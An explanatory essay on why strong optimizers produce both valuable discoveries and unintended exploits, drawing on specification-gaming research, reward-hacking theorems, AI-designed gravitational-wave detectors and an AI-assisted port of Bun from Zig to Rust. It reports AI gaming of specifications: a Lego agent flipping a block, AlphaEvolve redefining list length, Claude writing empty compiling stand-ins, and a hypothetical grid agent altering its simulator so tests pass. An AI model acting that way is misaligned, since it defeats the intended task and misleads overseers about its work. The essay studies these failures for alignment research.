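# Novel solutions and unintended extremes as one property of strong optimization

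## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

An optimizer is any process that searches many possible solutions to a problem and selects those that score highest on some criterion. A chess program that compares lines of play is one. So is reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which an agent tries actions repeatedly and keeps the behaviour that earns the most numerical reward. People build strong optimizers largely because they find solutions their builders had not thought of, but the same search also finds high-scoring solutions that nobody wanted.

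Two claims connect these facts. The common-source claim is that one feature of strong search produces both the valuable surprises and the unwanted ones. The proportionality claim is that whenever people make an optimizer more useful by loosening its restrictions, they take on a proportionate risk that they gave it the wrong goal. The second claim goes further than the first, although it is easily mistaken for a restatement of it.

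*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face and earned the reward without any stacking. The *specification* is the criterion the designers actually gave the optimizer. Here it was the height of the bottom face, but in other systems it may be a test suite, a written instruction or a learned judge. *Intended value* is how good a solution is by the standard the designers meant, whether or not they wrote it down. *Specification error* is the amount by which the specification overrates a solution, which for the flipped block was the whole reward. An *exploit* is a solution that, like the flipped block, satisfies the specification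 but defeats its purpose.

### Whitelists and blacklists

Designers almost always place restrictions on an optimizer, meaning limits on which solutions it may consider or carry out. The two basic forms are a blacklist, which permits everything except listed kinds of solution, and a whitelist, which permits only kinds that someone has listed or that the system classifies as familiar.

It is hard to say what counts as familiar, as Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* shows with an example about numbers. (Arbital was an online reference work, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, developed many of the ideas in its entries on the subject.) Someone has a category of numbers in mind and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. These answers fit "all odd numbers", "all odd numbers between 3 and 19", "all primes between 3 and 19", and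 a list of just the four numbers. The answers don't settle which rule the person meant, because the rules disagree only about numbers that nobody asked about. The broadest rule includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999, while the prime rule leaves out numbers as close to the examples as 9 and 15.

A whitelist needs a rule that is simple and narrow, admitting as little as possible beyond the known good cases. A list of only those cases is too narrow to be useful because it admits nothing new. Arbital's other example is a machine that must make a burrito after seeing five burritos as positive examples and five other things as negative examples. If it learns a broad rule, a burrito containing botulinum toxin may pass. Its designers can add that burrito to the negative examples, but then one containing ricin may pass, and if they add that too, one containing radioactive iodine may pass. None of the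 five good burritos was poisonous, so a narrow rule around them might exclude all these cases without anyone having to think of them, though it must still admit burritos beyond those five.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates how blacklists typically fail. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and it behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and cocaine becomes the best remaining plan. They penalise every scheduled drug, and the AI starts researching a new one. Later patches lead it to use a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do it. Each ban removes one option and leaves its nearest neighbour as the highest-ranked plan. According to the entry, this should be expected only when the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbours. In tic-tac-toe, a designer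 can forbid the centre square without needing further bans, because anyone can check that no other square plays the same role.

Whitelists also have weaknesses. Arbital concedes that a strong enough search inside the permitted region may still find something dangerous. A whitelist also excludes good solutions along with bad ones. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI sees human players running around in a game and is then given the goal of moving a box to the end of a room. A conservative plan stays on the ground, as the players did, even if the AI can fly. Flying is an *out-of-category solution*, a kind the designers had not considered when they wrote the specification. Widening the whitelist or shortening the blacklist lets more such solutions through.

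### Edge instantiation

One of the earliest proposals for aligning AI, or getting it to pursue what people intend, was to train it on smiling faces as examples of what to produce. The hope was that it would make people smile by making them happy. But suppose the machine can rearrange matter at will and has learned the simplest rule that separates smiling faces from everything else. It picks the plan that produces the most faces that fit this rule. Tiny faces take less matter, so the highest-scoring plan is to turn everything within reach into molecular smiley faces, which fit the rule but are far outside the range of human smiles the machine was trained on.

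This is *edge instantiation*, the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme case that people would not recognise as what they asked for. The idea is that maximizing pushes systematically towards the extremes of whatever the specification leaves open, which is a stronger claim than that the specification is ambiguous. If smiley faces of every size were equally likely to score highest, the story would illustrate only ordinary ambiguity.

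A machine capable of such feats may know what people meant, but that knowledge changes the outcome only if the selection gives weight to it, and in the story only the number of smiles counts. Narrowing the category helps somewhat. Counting only smiles on living human heads, and allowing only familiar ways of causing them, rules out the molecular faces. But heroin is a familiar way of causing smiles, and Arbital claims only that the narrower goal would come significantly closer to the intended one.

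The smiley-face example is a thought experiment about a machine with almost unlimited power, so it defines a concept but is not evidence of how often real optimizers go wrong.

### The argument in numbered steps

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* supplies the skeleton of the argument for a common source. A programmer considers a set of options $\Pi_N$ and concludes that one of them, $\pi_1$, scores highest on the specification $U$. The programmer also judges $\pi_1$ to be good by the standard that really matters, $V$. Building a machine to maximize $U$ therefore looks like a fine idea. But the machine searches a larger set, $\Pi_M$, which contains an option $\pi_0$ that the programmer never considered:

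$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1]$$

If $\pi_0$ is much worse than $\pi_1$ by the standard $V$, the programmer has a problem.

The entry's example comes from a 2009 talk by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing its own sensory data, and expected this to motivate science and art, since both find order in experience. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could score more easily by building a device that encrypts long regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Data that had looked random would suddenly compress almost to nothing. Schmidhuber had compared art and science only with the other options he had in mind, which did not include the encrypting device.

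Put together with neighbouring entries, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The designers wrote the specification with a limited set of solutions in view, namely those they could foresee.
2. The optimizer searches a larger set, and the best solutions are often ones the designers did not foresee.
3. The designers checked the specification only against the solutions they foresaw.
4. So the search gains most where the specification is least tested.

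The first premise is hard to dispute outside small, closed problems. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a chess novice cannot hold in mind everything a strong program might play. Tic-tac-toe is again the exception, since a person can learn to play it perfectly. Even an optimizer that is less competent overall than its designers can surprise them by searching a region that people handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes of surprising algorithms fit that description.

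The entry on *strong uncontainability* supports the second premise with a historical comparison. A clever person of the tenth century, asked how to cool a house, might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. Air conditioning would not occur to them. Even with the blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because it depends on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that they didn't know. The comparison shows that the best solution can lie outside what anyone would recognise as a solution. The entry also notes, on the other side, that some domains are well understood, and that no amount of intelligence should turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The comparison doesn't establish the "often" in premise 2, which is an empirical matter and surely varies from field to field.

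Some researchers have built the third premise into their methods. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a robot treats its stated reward as evidence about the true one, interpreted in light of the decision problem the designer had in mind. The follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states the assumption that designers tend to pick a reward because it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. This is a plausible modelling assumption, not a finding, and it leaves open how well the reward fits other environments.

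More direct support comes from users of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluation function scores them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and others working with it, reports that exploits are a frequent failure and "notoriously hard to foresee". In one user's run, AlphaEvolve defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The AlphaEvolve team had already collected common patterns behind such failures and given them to a second AI agent, which reviews each experiment before the search starts. The review caught common exploits, but others still commonly emerged during the search. Premise 3 would lead one to expect this, because an advance check covers the failures that somebody has already seen. The study gives no rate.

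In the discussion under the entry on unblocked strategies, a commenter questions whether people will build systems that have this problem. The commenter argues that a design that maximizes a stated goal and excludes a list of bad methods is so plainly hopeless that sensible engineers will do something else. According to the reply, the disagreement is over whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", even at some inner stage of their design. AlphaEvolve, at least, does this, and its users run into the problem.

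Drawing the conclusion takes more care than accepting the premises, because a specification that nobody has tried on a new kind of solution may still rank that solution correctly. The premises support a conclusion about where undetected errors could be, but not about how many there are.

### What the common source does and does not imply

The inequality above doesn't determine whether $\pi_0$ has higher or lower intended value than $\pi_1$. We call $\pi_0$ a discovery if its intended value is higher and an exploit if it is lower. The common-source claim is that, in both cases, the optimizer finds and selects a higher-scoring option outside $\Pi_N$.

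Krakovna and colleagues reached it from the practical side. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at the undesirable end and, at the desirable end, Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts. They add that there is no objective way to distinguish between the two types, which seems too strong if taken literally. Anyone can see that the flipped block is not on top of the blue one, but recognizing that as a failure takes knowledge of what the designers wanted, and the score contains only as much of that knowledge as they managed to put in. The essay points out that the flipped block is even a good sign for someone whose only aim is to test a learning algorithm.

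Two later papers make similar claims. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, gathered 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and concluded that "the same optimization process drives both paradigm-shifting breakthroughs and pathological exploits". Krakovna is a co-author, so this support is not quite independent, and cases chosen because they were surprising cannot show how common either outcome is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more theoretical version. The approach is promising because a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They see the danger in the AI's choice from a vast space of strategies, some of them extreme.

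None of this determines the ratio of discoveries to exploits. If a chess program that has had to follow human opening theory is allowed to play any legal move, it may find strong new openings. It will not find a fake win, because the rules identify every winning position exactly, a feature of chess that Arbital points out. If the Lego agent could at first only lift and place blocks, allowing it to flip them would add an exploit and nothing of value. Both cases involve the same kind of search, so the difference in results comes from the specification.

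Getting from the common source to proportionality requires a further premise, which the numbered argument does not supply. Exploits must make up a roughly constant share of the unforeseen solutions a search selects, or do a roughly constant amount of damage per unit of benefit. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit of a slight mistake that a poorer algorithm would miss, which is a reason to expect danger to grow with strength. They conclude that skill at specifying tasks must keep up with skill at finding solutions. If it can, the ratio of danger to benefit is not fixed.

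Even if a defender of proportionality concedes chess and restricts the claim to tasks with incomplete specifications, benefit and danger need not rise together at a fixed rate. Marklund and colleagues give a model in which they do not. They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which is roughly that however little information a specification may carry about what the designer wants, some specification within that limit, pursued with suitably limited optimization, does better on average than acting without any information. Under stronger assumptions, they also show that unlimited optimization of such a specification ends in catastrophe. Goldilocks' Law establishes only that a suitable setting exists, not how to find it, and individual outcomes can still be bad when the average is better.

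### Three measures of specification risk

*Specification risk* is the danger that the selected solution scores well but is bad. Whether this risk grows in proportion to usefulness depends on which of at least three reasonable measures one uses.

The simplest measure is the average specification error of the chosen solution, which is how far its score exceeds its intended value when both are on one scale. A second measure is the chance that the chosen solution is worse than doing nothing new. This requires a baseline, and a useful one is what Marklund and colleagues call contemporary value, the value of the designer's position before any AI is deployed. In their example of a utility company that wants an AI to maintain the software for its power grid, the baseline is the grid as people run it now. The third measure is expected harm, which includes both how often bad outcomes occur and how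 far below the baseline they fall. In the grid example, an agent scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. If that led to a large blackout, counting it as one failure among many would not show how much harm it did.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Three optimizers each return solutions that score 30, and the existing method is worth 12.

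| Optimizer | Intended value of its solutions | Average specification error | Chance of being worse than the existing method | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 20 | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 30 in 99 runs of 100, −970 in the other | 10 | 1% | 9.8 |
| C | 30 in half the runs, 10 in the rest | 10 | 50% | 1 |

Expected harm here is the average shortfall below 12, counting every run that reaches 12 as zero. All three optimizers are equally useful on average, with a mean intended value of 20, and they have the same average specification error. C is by far the riskiest by the second measure, and B is the riskiest by the third. A carries no risk by either. A proportionality claim can therefore be true of average error and false of harm, or the reverse.

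B is also the hardest of the three to catch. A team that tried it twenty times would have about a four in five chance of seeing no failures, in which case it would conclude that its specification was perfect.

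## How much of an optimizer's value lies outside known categories

The argument for a common source relies on the premise that the best solutions are often ones the designers did not foresee. How often this happens depends on how thoroughly people have explored the field and whether the task calls for anything new. People already know how to do much of the work they now give to optimizers.

### Rich domains

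A domain is *rich* relative to human intelligence if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and if people don't know enough about how it works to set firm bounds on what could happen in it.

Tic-tac-toe on paper, which people can learn to play perfectly, meets neither condition. Chess, taken purely as a set of rules, meets only the first, because nobody can search every line of play but the rules determine every legal move.

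In a chess match between two people in a room, a player who only wanted the record to show a win could choose moves that exploit the opponent's psychological weaknesses. The player could also bribe or drug the opponent, switch pieces while nobody is looking, pay the referee, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Nobody could list all the options. The same is true even of tic-tac-toe if the player can act on the world outside the board. Yudkowsky imagines a program that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

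A rich search space could contain better solutions outside the explored region, but people may already have found the best ones.

### Failing to think of a solution and failing to recognise one

One way people can miss a solution is by failing to imagine it. Someone trying to cool a house in the tenth century might never think of running a stream through the rooms, but would see at once why it would help if a neighbour suggested it.

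If the neighbour hands over the blueprint of an air conditioner instead, someone who doesn't know the physics behind it has no reason to prefer it to a drawing of any other arrangement of pipes. To recognize it as a solution, they would need to learn some physics or watch the machine run.

Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't consider everything it might do. It is *strongly* uncontainable if it can also succeed by means they wouldn't understand even if they saw them in advance. For example, a whitelist of the ways to cool a house that tenth-century experts recognised as sensible would allow diverting a stream through it but exclude air conditioning.

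However, we are judging this example with a thousand years of hindsight, and we can't tell from it which kind of failure is typical of the solutions optimizers find today.

### Computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, an American observatory, detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as the collision of two black holes. It sends laser light back and forth along two four-kilometre arms and measures changes in their relative length smaller than the width of a proton. Physicists spent decades on the design, so this is a field where the good ideas might plausibly have run out.

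In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better detector layouts. They estimate that ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, even before distances and reflectivities are chosen. That was too many to test one by one, so they built a template from a grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter or a one-way device for light and enclosed by four mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so a program could move between layouts by adjusting continuous settings. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these settings.

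Their program, Urania, started from a pool of thousands of designs and ran 1,000 local searches in parallel. Each search made small adjustments that improved a design's score in Finesse, a standard physics simulator. Better designs replaced their predecessors in the pool, while a separate procedure removed parts that had no effect. The effort took about 1.5 million CPU-hours.

The comparison with human work was stricter than many. The baseline was Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. Krenn and colleagues re-optimized more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target frequency range, so that a new design could not outperform Voyager merely by having better-tuned parts. The table gives the largest improvement in simulated sensitivity for each target.

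| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain over the original Voyager | Largest gain over the retuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Black-hole mergers in the early universe | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

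These are peak values, and the averages are lower. On average over its range, the best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as the retuned Voyager, and the best neutron-star design is 4.1 times as sensitive. Krenn and colleagues report 50 designs that beat the baseline, although their breakdown by target adds up to 59. Of those, 39 are for neutron-star mergers, whose expected signal lies outside the range where LIGO is most sensitive. The search may have done well there partly because human designers had concentrated on other frequencies.

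All these gains exist only in simulation, and the simulator's score was an imperfect guide. It sampled each range at 100 frequencies. When the team used fewer, Urania produced what they call pathological solutions, with very narrow resonances exactly on the scored frequencies. The main score also left out thermal noise, which comes from heat in the mirrors' coatings. After simplifying their best designs, the team found that those with very short optical cavities had unacceptably high thermal noise. They had to raise the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimize again.

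### How much of the designs people understood

Krenn and colleagues worked out the principles of three designs in detail. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, it took months to understand what the program had done. Its design included an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the detector. Adhikari, who had led the optimization of LIGO's detectors in the 2000s, said he would have dismissed the design as ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. His team concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise in a way that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment.

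Other parts of the designs also turned out to have human precedents. Most of the designs the team examined feed laser light into the arms from the side, which allows two 36-watt lasers to replace Voyager's single 152-watt one. The physicist Ronald Drever had proposed a similar arrangement. The supernova design lets light push on mirrors of only ten grams, which makes the signal about a thousand times stronger and adds little noise. Krenn and colleagues consider this a new generalization of a technique that physicists had already applied to LIGO's layout. The neutron-star design was the least intuitive, and the team gave up half of its sensitivity to get a simpler version.

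The detectors differ from the air conditioner in a tenth-century house because people already knew all the physics the designs needed and had written it into the simulator. They had not found the combination, and they were not inclined to take it seriously when they saw it. This is an intermediate case that the stream and air conditioner examples don't cover, where experts would reject a solution on sight but can show by calculation that it should work.

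Physicists outside the project have been less enthusiastic about the results. In *Strain sensitivity enhancement in a Grover-Michelson interferometer*, Manni, Schwarze and colleagues (2025) remark that the 50 designs tend to need a lot of equipment and to rely on less intuitive physics than designs derived from first principles. Their own unconventional layout, which replaces the central beam splitter with a component that can also send light back the way it came, shows that people can still find new designs in this field too. In their simulations, it outperforms a simplified model of the present LIGO detector by more than a factor of ten at some frequencies if the mirrors lose no light. With realistic losses, the advantage shrinks to narrow bands below 30 Hz. Adhikari himself estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if the program's ideas had been available when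 it was being built. That is far below the peak figures in the table, but it is still a large gain for an instrument that thousands of people have spent 40 years improving.

A smaller project by Krenn's group has been tested in a physical experiment. In the early 1990s, Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, so that they would share a single quantum state. Krenn's student Sören Arlt ran a design program on the same problem, and it produced a setup that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was convinced it had to be wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it was right, and that the program had found a simpler arrangement by using ideas from another branch of optics. Rejecting the design on Krenn's first judgment would have excluded a valid and better solution. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma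 at Nanjing University built the setup and confirmed in December 2024 that it worked.

These two cases show that experts can miss large improvements even after decades of work. But they became known because they were surprising, so they can't show how common such solutions are.

Even in this research, much of the progress consists of doing a known task faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to approximate the simulator Finesse and used the network to search for designs. On their largest grid, reaching a given sensitivity took just over 32 hours with the simulator alone and under three and a half hours with the network. They still checked the resulting designs in Finesse, because a search guided by an approximation is liable to find designs that the approximation scores too highly. They then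 used the corrected results to train the network further.

### Familiar work done faster

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, outside a browser. Its creator, Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in how the project is perceived.

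Sumner wanted as little novelty as possible in the code itself. He spent about three hours with Claude settling how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and wrote the results up as a guide. Claude then translated 1,448 files one by one, keeping the program's structure. Sumner wanted anyone who understood the old code to understand the new code, so he put off most rewriting in a more natural Rust style.

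The new part was the process around the translation. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about such tools, called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner instructed them to assume it was wrong. One of them caught a change that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

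The price was also new. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year, whereas the model usage cost about $165,000. He adds that the team would never have stopped everything else for a year, and would realistically have kept fixing the same kinds of bug indefinitely. So nobody would otherwise have carried out the port, although programmers already understood the kinds of steps it involved.

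He could check the result because Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and did not depend on the language Bun itself was written in. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. All of them passed on every platform before he merged the new code, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This suggests that Anthropic was already shipping the new version to users, which is some outside evidence that it works in everyday use.

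The tests still missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all of which his team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the translation put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from finished releases, so a feature worked for developers testing the program but broke for users. In another, Claude left in a placeholder number that cut the maximum number of stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, and after 2,000 builds of a test project in a single process, it uses 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version.

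### What a whitelist would cost

For the detectors, the comparison with the retuned Voyager comes close to measuring the cost directly. Retuning is what an optimizer can do if its whitelist contains one familiar layout and lets it change only the settings. The last column of the table is therefore roughly what that whitelist would have cost at its worst point, between 2.2 and 5.3 times in simulated sensitivity. It would not have given up everything. For the early black-hole mergers, the largest gain was 9.5 times over the original Voyager but only 2.2 times over the retuned one, which suggests that tuning a familiar design captured much of the benefit. (The two peaks may fall at different frequencies, so dividing one by the other would be too precise.)

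How many discoveries a whitelist excludes also depends on whether it lists parts or whole layouts. Krenn and colleagues restricted their program to known optical components, with limits on mirror mass, path length and light power, and all of their new designs satisfied those restrictions. A whitelist of known layouts would have excluded every one of these designs. So would a rule that admitted only what an expert found plausible, given Adhikari's and Krenn's first reactions.

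In the Bun port, Sumner would have lost very little by using a whitelist. His translation guide was already close to one, since it specified which Rust pattern Claude should use for each Zig pattern, and the benefits he reports did not require an unfamiliar design. But a whitelist would not have prevented one problem he ran into. At one stage he asked for every part of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. A whitelist of familiar kinds of code would have allowed the stand-ins, because programmers write them every day.

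## Why a search for the highest score ends at unintended extremes

The empty stand-ins that Claude wrote for Bun fit a general pattern that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge.org. If an optimizer controls many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

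Variables that the objective omits go to extremes because they usually compete with the variables it mentions for something limited, such as money, time or space. As long as some of an omitted variable is left, the optimizer can convert it into a higher score, so the search stops only when there is nothing left to convert. Carelessness alone would let the omitted variables drift, sometimes up and sometimes down. A variable that doesn't compete can stay where it is, which is one reason for the "often" in Russell's observation.

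### An example with two variables

Suppose that intended value depends on two goods, $a$ and $b$, which share a fixed budget:

$$V = \ln a + \ln b, \qquad a + b = 10$$

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and having almost none of either good is terrible. The specification rewards only $a$, which starts at 2.

| $a$ (the score) | $b$ | Intended value |
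|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

Moving a little of the budget from $b$ to $a$ changes intended value at the rate $1/a - 1/b$. This rate is positive while $a$ is smaller than $b$ and negative once $a$ is larger, so continuing to move budget first raises intended value and then lowers it. By $a = 8$ the whole gain is gone, and intended value falls without limit as $b$ nears zero. The score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score couldn't tell the helpful part from the harmful part.

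Nothing in this example is new to the designers, so it doesn't explain why novelty and danger occur together. Suppose every known method can raise $a$ only to 5. The designers would then have seen the specification work every time they tried it. An optimizer that found a new way of turning $b$ into $a$ could go past 5, and the new method would cause the damage.

The harm also depends on the shape of intended value. If it were $a + b$, every exchange would leave it at 10, and omitting $b$ from the specification would do no harm. How far $b$ can fall matters too. If something prevents it from going below 3, maximizing $a$ ends at an intended value of 3.04, which is still better than the starting point.

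### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this kind of harm is certain. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ on the state of the world $s$ forces trade-offs, because increasing any attribute uses up more of what the constraint allows. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the $L$ attributes and increases with each one included. The robot then maximizes this objective.

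If the process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would let it raise a mentioned attribute, so the process would not have settled.

Ending at the minimum is not necessarily bad, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. The first is that for every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ to the person,

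$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\},$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually drives the person's utility below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective mentions and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The example with $a$ and $b$ qualifies if one measures each good by its logarithm, which has no minimum.

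Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The best state has each at 5, for a total utility of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Diversity and well-being end at their minimum of zero, while revenue and engagement quality end at about 7.07 each, for a total of 14.1. The loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

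The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Without compactness, the person could choose an incomplete objective that the robot might pursue to the limit while repeatedly returning to an acceptable state. The most natural reason to expect compactness is diminishing returns, which are common but don't apply to everything people value.

Harm is also no longer guaranteed if the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute exactly where it was. Any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a gain for the person. But this restriction can prevent the robot from improving anything. In the two-variable example, holding $b$ at 8 leaves no room to raise $a$, so the robot can do nothing. It could make a safe gain only if part of the budget were unused. With $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, for instance, it could raise $a$ to 6 without changing $b$, and intended value would go from 2.08 to 3.18. Zhuang and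 Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to make a robot leave many unlisted attributes unchanged.

Their other remedy is to let the person change the objective as the robot works. On its own this guarantees very little, because a robot might destroy an enormous amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before anyone can react. In the worst case, the person does best to switch it off immediately. But if the robot wastes nothing and works slowly enough, the person can keep rewarding whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the two-variable example, rewarding $a$ until it reaches 5 and then stopping would keep the benefit and avoid the harm, but the person would have to see $b$ falling and know that it matters.

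A small error in the reward can lead to an extreme, just as leaving out a variable can. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at a stepping stone or move on to its real goal, which gives a large reward $M$ but then commits it to a very long spell in an ordinary state. If the designers mistakenly give the stepping stone a reward of $M/20$, collecting that reward continually yields a higher average than going for the real goal, so the agent never moves on. This is one constructed example, but it shows that an error that is small at each point can become large when an optimizer can return to it indefinitely.

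### Restrictions that make a safe specification possible

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider optimization that continues to the limit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask the stricter question of whether any improvement in the score, at any stage, could make the true outcome worse. They compare *policies*, complete rules for what an agent does in each situation. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A pair that only one of the functions ranks as equal does not make them hackable.

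Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, though the owner prefers the reverse. But if the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never ranks any two of the eight possible cleaning plans in the opposite order from the owner, so a specification can be incomplete and still be safe.

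This safety depends on the robot having only those eight plans. If it can also act at random, one new plan is to clean the attic 99 percent of the time and do nothing otherwise. This plan earns an average reward of 0.99 and is worth 0.99 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen earns no reward but is worth 1. The reward now ranks the worse plan higher, although that plan is worth only 0.01 less to the owner.

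Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only in trivial cases. Either one of them is constant and so ranks nothing, or both rank every policy identically. The reason is that the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a),$$

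where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F_\pi(s,a)$ measures how often the policy does so, counting later visits for less. Two sums with genuinely different weights slope in different directions. If the agent can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction, some small change goes up one slope and down the other.

Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial safe pairs always exist for a finite set of policies. The gaps between the policies leave room to change the weights slightly without reversing the order of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, and gives a different proof of the impossibility result.

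Forbidding bad policies is therefore not enough. The impossibility result still holds if designers limit the agent to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, because the agent can still vary its behaviour slightly in every direction. A restriction that leaves gaps between the allowed policies can make a safe incomplete specification possible, and it need not reduce usefulness much. These models have finitely many deterministic policies, and by a standard result at least one of them is optimal under the true reward. Restricting the agent to deterministic policies therefore gives up none of the achievable value, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every gain in safety requires a fixed loss of usefulness.

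The theorem only establishes that safe pairs exist. Designers who can't write down the true reward can't directly check whether theirs belongs to one. A guarantee for a particular reward may have to be very narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable over two policies, a trusted reference policy and the policy that scores highest on the repaired reward. Switching from the first to the second can't raise the repaired score while lowering the true one. The guarantee doesn't cover any other policy the agent might pass through on the way.

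Hackability is also a much weaker finding than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because the definition counts tiny reversals and ones that no search would ever encounter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and score badly for it. They conclude that designers who optimize a reward function must prevent hacking by limiting either the policies or the optimization.

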